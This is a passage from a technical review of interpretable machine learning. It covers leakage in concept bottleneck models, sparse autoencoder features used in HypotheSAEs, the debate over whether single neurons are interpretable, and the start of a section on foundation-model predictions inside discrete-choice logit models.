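Disentanglement measures whether each score tracks one concept. A random forest predicts the true concepts from the scores, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of score $i$'s usefulness that goes to concept $j$. The disentanglement of score $i$ is

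$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

It is 1 if the score helps with only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With four concepts, a score that helps equally with fringe and hair colour but not with the other two gets 0.5.

| Data set | Model | Outcome F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
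| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
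| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The clearest case is the label-free model on Shapes3D, which detects red pills almost as well as the ordinary bottleneck but has poor concept scores. Its LEAK of 0.64 means that much of the information about red pills is in scores that should be irrelevant to them, such as the one for floor colour. On CelebA, all three published designs predict the outcome slightly better than the ordinary bottleneck, but their concepts are much worse.

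Debole and colleagues describe the concept AUCs as areas under the ROC curve, but a value of 0.25 would then mean that the scores tend to rank images without a concept above images with it, which they do not comment on. The numbers would make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about the proportion of images that have the concept. Each Shapes3D scene has one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape, so 5 of the 42 concepts are true and guessing would average about 0.12. The ordinary bottleneck scores far higher whichever measure was used, and it also scores far higher on disentanglement.

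Poor labelling is part of the problem. On Shapes3D, LLaVA-Phi3's labels had a precision and recall of only 0.13, probably because the artificial scenes look different from its training images. These models are small and dated, and current ones would surely label colours and shapes better. Better labels would not eliminate leakage, though, because the ordinary bottleneck has a LEAK of 0.41 on CelebA even with human labels.

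The wording of the questions may explain Naïve's LEAK of 0.99 on CelebA. Each prompt first named the class of the training image and then asked about the concept. If the prompt said the image showed a man, LLaVA-Phi3's answers about lipstick or a goatee could reflect that label as much as the picture. The exact figure is still odd because, by the formula, a LEAK of 0.99 requires an average F1 of at least 0.99, but Naïve itself reached only 0.95 with all 39 concepts.

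### Why the birds seem not to leak

LEAK is close to zero for most models on CUB, but this is weak evidence that their concepts are clean. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the usual 112 labels come from a majority vote within each species. Every photograph of a species gets the same labels, even if the bird's legs are hidden. The "true" labels therefore work as a code for the species, and the scores can hardly contain more information about it than those labels do.

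Labels for what each photograph shows are far less informative. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on these per-image labels, the best was 37.5% accurate, while papers on concept bottlenecks often report over 70%. The labels are noisy because a single annotator marked each image, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But the per-image and per-species labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that matches the species labels much more often than that must be scoring concepts that are not visible, presumably by recognizing the species.

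To find where the extra information comes from, they restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting species from the scores fell from 72% with an ordinary network to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and 76.2%, because some attributes do not fit in a small patch. Even the 33-pixel scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. With species labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly relied on the head, which is a good guide to the species.

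Blurring the part of an image that a concept refers to can test any bottleneck. Saralajew and colleagues tried this on a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. The score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have found almost no reason for the change in the scores.

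### Leakage in bits

LEAK depends on the order of the concepts and on what a linear classifier can extract. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with information theory instead. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, which is 1 bit for an even split between two outcomes. The mutual information $I(a,b)$ is how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. Knowing $a$ therefore removes a share $R(a) = I(a,y)/H(y)$ of the uncertainty about the outcome. For a concept with true value $c_i$ and score $\hat c_i$, the concepts-task leakage is the extra share that the score removes, with negative values counted as zero:

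$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\{R(\hat c_i) - R(c_i),\ 0\}$$

If the four photographs above were the whole population, the true value of "young" would give 0 bits about the outcome. The score would give 1 bit, because each of its four values belongs to one person, so CTL would be 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. If $S(a,b) = I(a,b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ stands for what $a$ and $b$ reveal about each other, then

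$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{S(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - S(c_i, c_j),\ 0\}$$

Parisini and colleagues compared these measures with models' accuracy after users correct every concept. Two of the models predicted all the concepts and the outcome perfectly, so ordinary accuracy could not distinguish them. When the true concept values were filled in, one model matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on those values, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. Across eight versions of their data sets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For the oracle impurity score, an older measure that Debole and colleagues also report, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

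CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that several scores carry only in combination. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the whole set at once:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Leakage is the information the scores still give about the outcome once all the true concepts are known. The estimate comes from two classifiers, one with the scores and one without, and depends on how good they are. In simulations, it usually fell as the built-in leakage fell, but some estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be.

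A low leakage score does not make a model interpretable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores lower because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Concepts that mean nothing

If the concepts explain the predictions, replacing them with meaningless ones should make the predictions much less accurate. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and fitted a classifier to the resulting scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier was about as accurate with random directions as with the same number of real concepts. Its accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as they added more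 random directions.

This follows from the algebra of the phrase vectors. The classifier can recover the embedding from enough random projections of it. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the number needed can be well below the number of coordinates, because embeddings tend to occupy only a small part of the available space.

They then measured the damage on images of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. There were 36 classes, so guessing would be about 3% accurate. One classifier learned from the model's scores, and another applied the correct rule, such as assigning a red striped square to the red-striped-square class.

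| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Label-free with CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| VLG with Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show when the concept scores are poor. Concept accuracy can also mislead, as the VLG row shows, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a detector that rarely finds anything is usually right. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so these simple shapes on white backgrounds are a hard test for it, and the 0.04 should not be taken as typical.

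Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out, but the concept layer learns systematic ones. For example, if a model labels every stretch of water "boat", the layer learns to detect water when it should detect boats.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found another way that VLG can classify accurately with meaningless concepts. The original pipeline assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. Learning a concept that is marked in only one species is therefore nearly the same as learning the species. With random words as concepts, VLG came close to the accuracy of the black box on CUB while using one or two concepts per prediction. When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts.

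### Remedies and their costs

**Hard scores.** Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences that revealed the sex in the "young" example. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), rounding substantially lowered a plain bottleneck's accuracy on CUB. Even after rounding, a pattern of 112 zeros and ones can still identify a species. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding an ordinary bottleneck's scores lowered the accuracy of species predictions based on them from 57% to 52% with per-image labels, but only from 69.0% to 68.5% with species labels.

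*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with text. A multimodal model writes captions with class names removed, and a separate classifier predicts the class from them. The paper calls this leakage-free by construction, but a model that recognizes a species could still mention features it associates with that species, whether or not they are visible. The method also cannot explain an existing image model, because it builds a new one.

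**Independent training** fits the linear layer to the true concept labels and uses the model's scores only for prediction. The scores may still contain hidden information, but the layer cannot learn to exploit it. This method requires someone to label the concepts in the training images. Vision-language designs are meant to avoid that labeling, so they fit the linear layer to the model's own scores.

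**Fewer concepts per prediction.** A sparse layer cannot combine hundreds of scores to rebuild the embedding. One way to count the concepts behind a prediction is to multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and find the fewest concepts whose contributions make up 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count is three. When De Santis and colleagues limited the average count to five, a label-free model reached 58.1% on CUB, compared with 71.1% averaged over limits from 5 to 30 and 76.7% for the black box. Their version of VLG without class assignments fell only from 72.3% to 69.1%. The limit reduces leakage but does not remove it, since random words still did much better than chance.

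A linear final layer can cause leakage. If the outcome depends on a combination of concepts that the layer cannot express, the concept scores may absorb that combination. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the outcome was not a linear function of the concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore combines a penalty on leakage with a final network built from learned curves, and reports the best trade-off among the methods it compares. A plain additive model would not be enough for yes-or-no concepts, because they gain nothing from curves. It would also need terms for pairs of concepts, which would make it harder to read.

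A **residual channel** also passes some unnamed numbers from the image network to the final layer, so that training is less likely to push extra information into the named scores. The risk is that the model relies almost entirely on the unnamed numbers.

### How much leakage to accept

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are almost never complete. With only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the bottleneck's.

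He calls leakage benign if the extra information is separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after all concepts are set to their true values. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved the predictions of models that had barely responded to corrections before.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species with those of the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two independently trained models and 2.0 without the penalty. He takes this as a sign that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way. But the comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The jump from 47.6% to 73.3% suggests that the unnamed numbers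 determine many of the predictions.

Parisini and colleagues are more cautious, particularly about medicine. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images by first scoring concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover, so the model may encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. They accept that some leakage of this kind may be tolerable, depending on the use.

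The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because the biopsy model fails Espinosa Zarlenga's own test for benign leakage. Its extra information is contained in a named score, so correcting the score can erase it. If that information entered through a separate unnamed input, the doctor could correct the grade without losing it and see how much of the recommendation came from the unnamed input.

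## Sparse autoencoder features in linear models

Lists of phrases or questions contain only the concepts that a person or a language model proposed in advance. A sparse autoencoder first finds recurring patterns in the embeddings, and a person or a language model then names each pattern based on the inputs in which it appears.

An autoencoder is a network that recodes its input and then reconstructs the input from the code. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a version that turns a text embedding $e$ into a code $z$ and then back into an approximate embedding $\hat e$:

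$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code has $M$ entries, called features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero, so at most $k$ features are active for any text. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error $\lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2$, without outcome labels.

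The reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions, $\hat e = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the $j$th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a variant that uses the same kind of sum but keeps the code sparse with a penalty during training instead of a fixed limit.

In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for prices, (0, 1) for rude staff and (−0.6, −0.8) for plans to return. The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero and $k$ is 1. A review with the embedding (0.5, 2.0) has raw activations of 0.5, 2.0 and −1.9. The encoder keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 2.0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0, 2.0). The squared error is 0.25 because the code drops the faint mention of prices.

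Sparsity suits regression because only a few terms contribute to each prediction. For restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues use 1,024 features with at most 32 active at once. Sparsity also removes the rotation problem of raw embeddings. Rotating every embedding leaves each text's code unchanged if the encoder and decoder are rotated to match. Rotating the code itself would spread each text over many features, exceeding the limit of $k$ active features.

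Because the reconstruction is linear in the features, a linear model on the features can match any linear probe on the reconstructed embedding. If the model does worse than a linear probe on the original embedding, either the reconstruction has lost useful information or the model has overfitted its larger set of coefficients.

### From texts to tested hypotheses

Movva and colleagues call their method HypotheSAEs. It takes texts with an outcome, such as headlines and their clicks, and produces a short list of concepts that predict the outcome:

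1. An OpenAI model embeds each text as 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder learns features from those embeddings.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ on the absolute size of the coefficients (the lasso). The method adjusts $\lambda$ until the required number of features remain, usually 20.
3. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and suggests a concept that separates them. It makes three suggestions, and the method keeps the one that works best on 200 further texts.
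4. GPT-4o-mini marks whether each named concept is present in texts held back from the earlier steps. A second regression on these marks shows which concepts still predict the outcome.

The last step doesn't use the autoencoder. Its inputs are answers to yes-or-no questions, as in QA-Emb, but the questions come from patterns in the data. Testing these answers is sensible because a reader will see only the feature's name, so the name itself should predict the outcome.

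Movva and colleagues tested the method on three real data sets. Upworthy, a news site, had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. The first task was to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate. The other two were to predict the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. The training sets had about 8,800 headline pairs, 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speech excerpts.

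The three rival methods also produce named concepts. BERTopic groups texts into topics, which a language model then labels. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name the network's internal units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to propose hypotheses. Each method produced 20 concepts. The table gives the number of concepts that were significant on held-out texts, after correcting for 20 tests, and the accuracy of a regression on all 20.

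| Method | Headlines: significant, AUROC | Yelp: significant, $R^2$ | Congress: significant, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15, 0.69 | 15, 0.76 | 15, 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1, 0.62 | 12, 0.65 | 10, 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5, 0.66 | 11, 0.58 | 8, 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3, 0.65 | 12, 0.78 | 5, 0.68 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the regression explains. HypoGeniC has a slightly higher $R^2$ on Yelp, but its strongest concepts include disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. The concepts from HypotheSAEs include food poisoning and dishonest business practices, which are more informative for a restaurant owner.

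Movva and colleagues also used two other collections, encyclopedia articles and bills in Congress, where they knew the correct concepts in advance because they had built the outcome from existing topic labels. The average F1 between the concepts found and the true topics was between 0.47 and 0.67, compared with 0.40 to 0.65 for BERTopic, the next-best method.

HypotheSAEs is also faster and cheaper than NLParam, because it doesn't need a language model to process the whole training set. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices, compared with 15 hours and $70 for NLParam. Without the check on the names, it cost $0.15 and still produced 14 significant concepts.

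The speeches also allow a comparison with n-gram counts. An earlier study listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker's party, and a regression on their counts reached an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant concepts from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. One of the phrases was "oil companies", which doesn't show whether the speaker was for or against them. The matching concept was criticism of oil companies.

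A significant concept can still be uninformative. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine procedural request. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and ran most of the daily business, so the phrase probably reflects who was in charge more than what the party believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to handle such cases. The selection step is an ordinary regression, so a researcher can add known variables to it and look for features that still matter after controlling for them.

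### Sparse features against plain probes

The three competing methods did not include a plain regression on the embedding, because that would produce no concepts to list. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with plain classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

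The researchers ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network, at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They trained five plain methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on these activations. For the sparse version, they used public autoencoders with 16,000 to a million features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

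In most of their tests, Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods as a practitioner would. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with only the plain methods available and once with the sparse ones added. Validation scores are misleading when labels are corrupted or the test data differ from the training data, so in those two cases they compared a single sparse probe with plain logistic regression.

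| Condition | What varied | Effect of the sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain at any level |
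| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse |

The scarce-data result is the most surprising, because hybrid designs often rely on the argument that, with few examples, a regression on a handful of meaningful features should beat one on thousands of unnamed numbers. Newer types of autoencoder did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. Less sparse autoencoders, which have more active features per text, also gave more accurate probes.

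An earlier test on a single data set found a small advantage for sparse features. It used each feature's highest activation in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest activation, the share of tasks on which the sparse probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also use the whole text, through learned weights on each token. They describe a sample of 60 tasks, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the individual figures are rough.

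One of the failures under distribution shift occurred because a feature for the phrase "living room" was not active on the French phrase at all. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", would lead a reader to expect it to work in any language.

### Finding concepts without predicting better

The two studies agree where they overlap. Movva and colleagues measured accuracy at each stage of their method. On the headlines, accuracy fell most at the first stage, where a regression on all 288 features had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one on the original embeddings. On the speeches, accuracy fell only when they cut 4,096 features to 20. On Yelp, most of the drop came from replacing features with named concepts, which lowered $R^2$ by 0.06.

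Features cannot contain more information than the embedding from which the autoencoder computes them, so they could improve predictions only by making the task easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues found no sign of that.

A dictionary of features suits discovery better than a plain probe, which produces only one direction for each outcome. If surprise, embarrassment and video all attract clicks, the probe's direction blends them, and the headlines that score highest on it may not share any one trait. The dictionary separates the three, so a researcher can name and test each one.

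Rare concepts add to the difference. Headlines that mention photographs or images were much more likely to win their comparison, with a gap of 0.26, the largest on the list. But the AUROC of that concept alone was only 0.51, because few headlines mention images. An editor might find the concept useful, even though it hardly improves the ranking of headlines overall.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can train a plain probe for a concept they already know and have labels for, but need a method that can produce a list of concepts when they want ones nobody has thought of. They also developed HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in this argument, but Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that a plain probe finds only one coarse feature where a dictionary can separate several.

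Plain probes can also reveal flaws in a dataset when a single cue dominates. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a task of distinguishing human-written from machine-written text, and noticed that one of the best sparse autoencoder features was active mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. They later applied a plain probe to millions of tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have revealed the problem.

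Another feature helped them find wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than the plain probe did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels.

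### What a feature's name leaves out

HypotheSAEs uses a language model to name each feature from 20 texts. To test how much the name matters, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 Yelp features and scored each name by its F1 at distinguishing 100 texts that activate the feature strongly from 100 that activate it weakly. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best name of each feature and 0.53 for the worst. A regression on the best names had an $R^2$ of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the worst. For one feature, the worst name, about managers responding to complaints, predicted almost nothing, while the best name, about billing and refund disputes, predicted ratings.

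A name that applied to all 200 texts would score an F1 of 0.67 on this test, so 0.79 is not very high. The test also covers only the top and bottom tenth of the texts that activate the feature. The name may fit the middle 80% poorly, but their activations still affect which features the lasso selects.

A theorem by Movva and colleagues shows how much a poor name can cost. Let $S$ be the gap in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without something. If $Z$ marks the texts in which the feature is active and $\hat Z$ those that fit its name, then

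$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr(\hat Z = 0), \Pr(Z = 0)\}}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the name. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts and has a gap of 0.25. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or 0.105, so the name has a gap of at least 0.145. If both are 0.79, the guaranteed gap is only 0.03. The theorem shows why good names matter, but its guarantee is weak for effects as small as those in the headlines.

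Automatic names can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who saw that description beside a large coefficient would misunderstand what the model was using, even if the model predicted well.

Features can differ even when their descriptions are similar. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features whose standard descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the language model's answer when the researchers altered its strength. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to be about blue, but closer inspection showed that one was not specific to blue.

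The size of the dictionary affects how broad each feature is. With 16 features, an autoencoder for restaurant reviews might have one for prices. With 32, it might have separate features for high and low prices, which is known as feature splitting. The larger dictionary is better for predicting ratings if the two features have opposite effects, but it can also produce near-duplicates. Six of the 15 significant Yelp concepts are about bad service or staff behaviour. All six passed the test with 10,000 held-out reviews, but the coefficient on each describes its effect only when the other five stay the same, which is hard to imagine in a real review.

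In a related fault called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose one feature represents hygiene problems and another represents food poisoning. A review about food poisoning should activate both, but the autoencoder can use one fewer of its $k$ active features by building the hygiene direction into the food-poisoning feature. The hygiene feature then doesn't activate on some of the worst hygiene problems, and its coefficient describes only the rest. The final step of HypotheSAEs avoids this because GPT-4o-mini marks every review that fits the feature's name, whether or not the feature was active.

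The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that autoencoders trained with different seeds often learn different features. A milder form of the problem that sparsity was meant to solve therefore remains, because a coefficient is definite only for one dictionary. A held-out test shows whether a concept on the list predicts the outcome, but it doesn't test concepts that another seed would have found. A researcher can train several autoencoders and see which concepts recur. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead uses an autoencoder trained on an outside corpus, so the dictionary is at least fixed before the study begins.

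*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so sensible feature names are not evidence that the network learned the concepts. This matters a lot for claims about how a language model works, but less for HypotheSAEs, whose claims are about headlines and clicks and are checked without the network.

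### Single neurons as inputs

Sparse autoencoders became popular because most researchers thought that a network's individual neurons could not be interpreted. In a language model, neurons are the hidden units of the layers that process each token separately. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so their representations must overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still gives this explanation.

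In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures make sense given their history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes.

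Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model in more detail. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the contrast was with random text, which is an easier test than distinguishing strong from weak activations, as in HypotheSAEs, so the 95% does not show that neurons have better descriptions than features.

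The sparsity figure also comes from one model, in which only a few blocks of neurons process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons for every token, had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of them. The share was smaller in the larger models, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

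Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One example is a neuron that adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though its automatic description doesn't mention John.

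A regression takes the neuron's activation as its input, though, so what makes the neuron fire matters most. A coefficient on the John neuron would combine texts about hacking with texts about the Bible. "The next word is John" accurately describes what they share, but it would be of little use to someone studying either subject. Evidence that neurons have tidy outputs therefore doesn't show that they make good regression inputs.

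If neurons turn out to be readable enough, they have the practical advantage of being part of the frozen model, so there is no second network to train, no reconstruction error and no dictionary that changes with the random seed. But the coordinates of an embedding are not neurons, and they would still be unnamed. Someone who gets embeddings from a commercial service, as Movva and colleagues did, usually has no access to the neurons. A small autoencoder can also adapt to one collection of reviews, whereas a neuron's level of detail is fixed.

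The regression would also have to change form. If a neuron's positive and negative poles have different functions, a single coefficient forces them to have opposite effects. Replacing the activation $a$ with two inputs, $\max(a, 0)$ and $\max(-a, 0)$, gives each pole its own coefficient. Tigges and colleagues find that their descriptions work best for strong activations, so a shape function that stays flat until the activation is large would be easier to interpret than a straight line. Neurons also produce a value for every token, so the modeler has to decide how to combine these values into one number per text. Autoencoders trained on a language model's activations have the same problem. Researchers at Anthropic reported in June 2026 that they had tried averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before applying the autoencoder.

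The closest evidence on prediction comes from a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), in which Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labels and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features compare with those two methods in much the same way. A more direct test would be to run the selection and naming steps of HypotheSAEs on the neurons of an open model and count how many concepts hold up on held-out texts.

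## Foundation model predictions inside a travel and product choice model

A hybrid can also use the pretrained model's final prediction directly, without extracting features or concepts. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for choices such as how people travel or which product they buy, using a method called TabFM-Logit. The readable part of TabFM-Logit is a standard economic model whose inputs are measured columns such as price and travel time, so its coefficients have a clear meaning from the start. That meaning is hard to preserve after adding a more accurate but opaque predictor.

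### The multinomial logit and the value of time

The standard model is the multinomial logit, which extends logistic regression to more than two options. Each option $k$ has a utility $V_k$, a weighted sum of its attributes, and people choose it with probability

$$P_k = \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Suppose the coefficients are −0.03 per minute of travel and −0.02 per Swiss franc. (The numbers are invented.)

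| Option | Minutes | Francs | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 60 | 30 | −2.40 | 0.24 |
| Car | 45 | 40 | −2.15 | 0.31 |
| Maglev | 20 | 60 | −1.80 | 0.44 |

Making the train ten minutes faster raises its utility by 0.3, and a fare increase of 15 francs cancels that exactly. Ten minutes are therefore worth 15 francs, or 90 francs an hour. This is the value of time, the ratio of the two coefficients:

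$$\frac{\beta_{\text{time}}}{\beta_{\text{cost}}} = \frac{-0.03}{-0.02} = 1.5 \text{ francs per minute}$$

For something people want, such as an extra function on a device, the same ratio with its sign reversed is the willingness to pay.

The ratio is more informative than either coefficient alone. As Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, choice data determine the coefficients only up to a common scale factor, which shrinks as the unexplained variation in choices grows. This factor cancels in the ratio. Governments also depend on the ratio to value time savings, which are typically the largest single component of the benefits of transport schemes, according to a University of Leeds case study for REF 2021, a national assessment of British research.

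### Auditing the response to price

Wang and colleagues use two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and Mitra. Both take labelled rows as part of their input and predict new rows without any change to their weights. The tests cover three data sets:

- Swissmetro has 10,719 survey answers about trips between Swiss cities by train, by car or by a proposed underground maglev line.
- LPMC has 81,086 real trips in London on foot, by bicycle, by public transport or by car.
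- IoT-Wearables has 6,362 survey choices by 728 people among three wearable devices, which differ in price, functions and security labelling.

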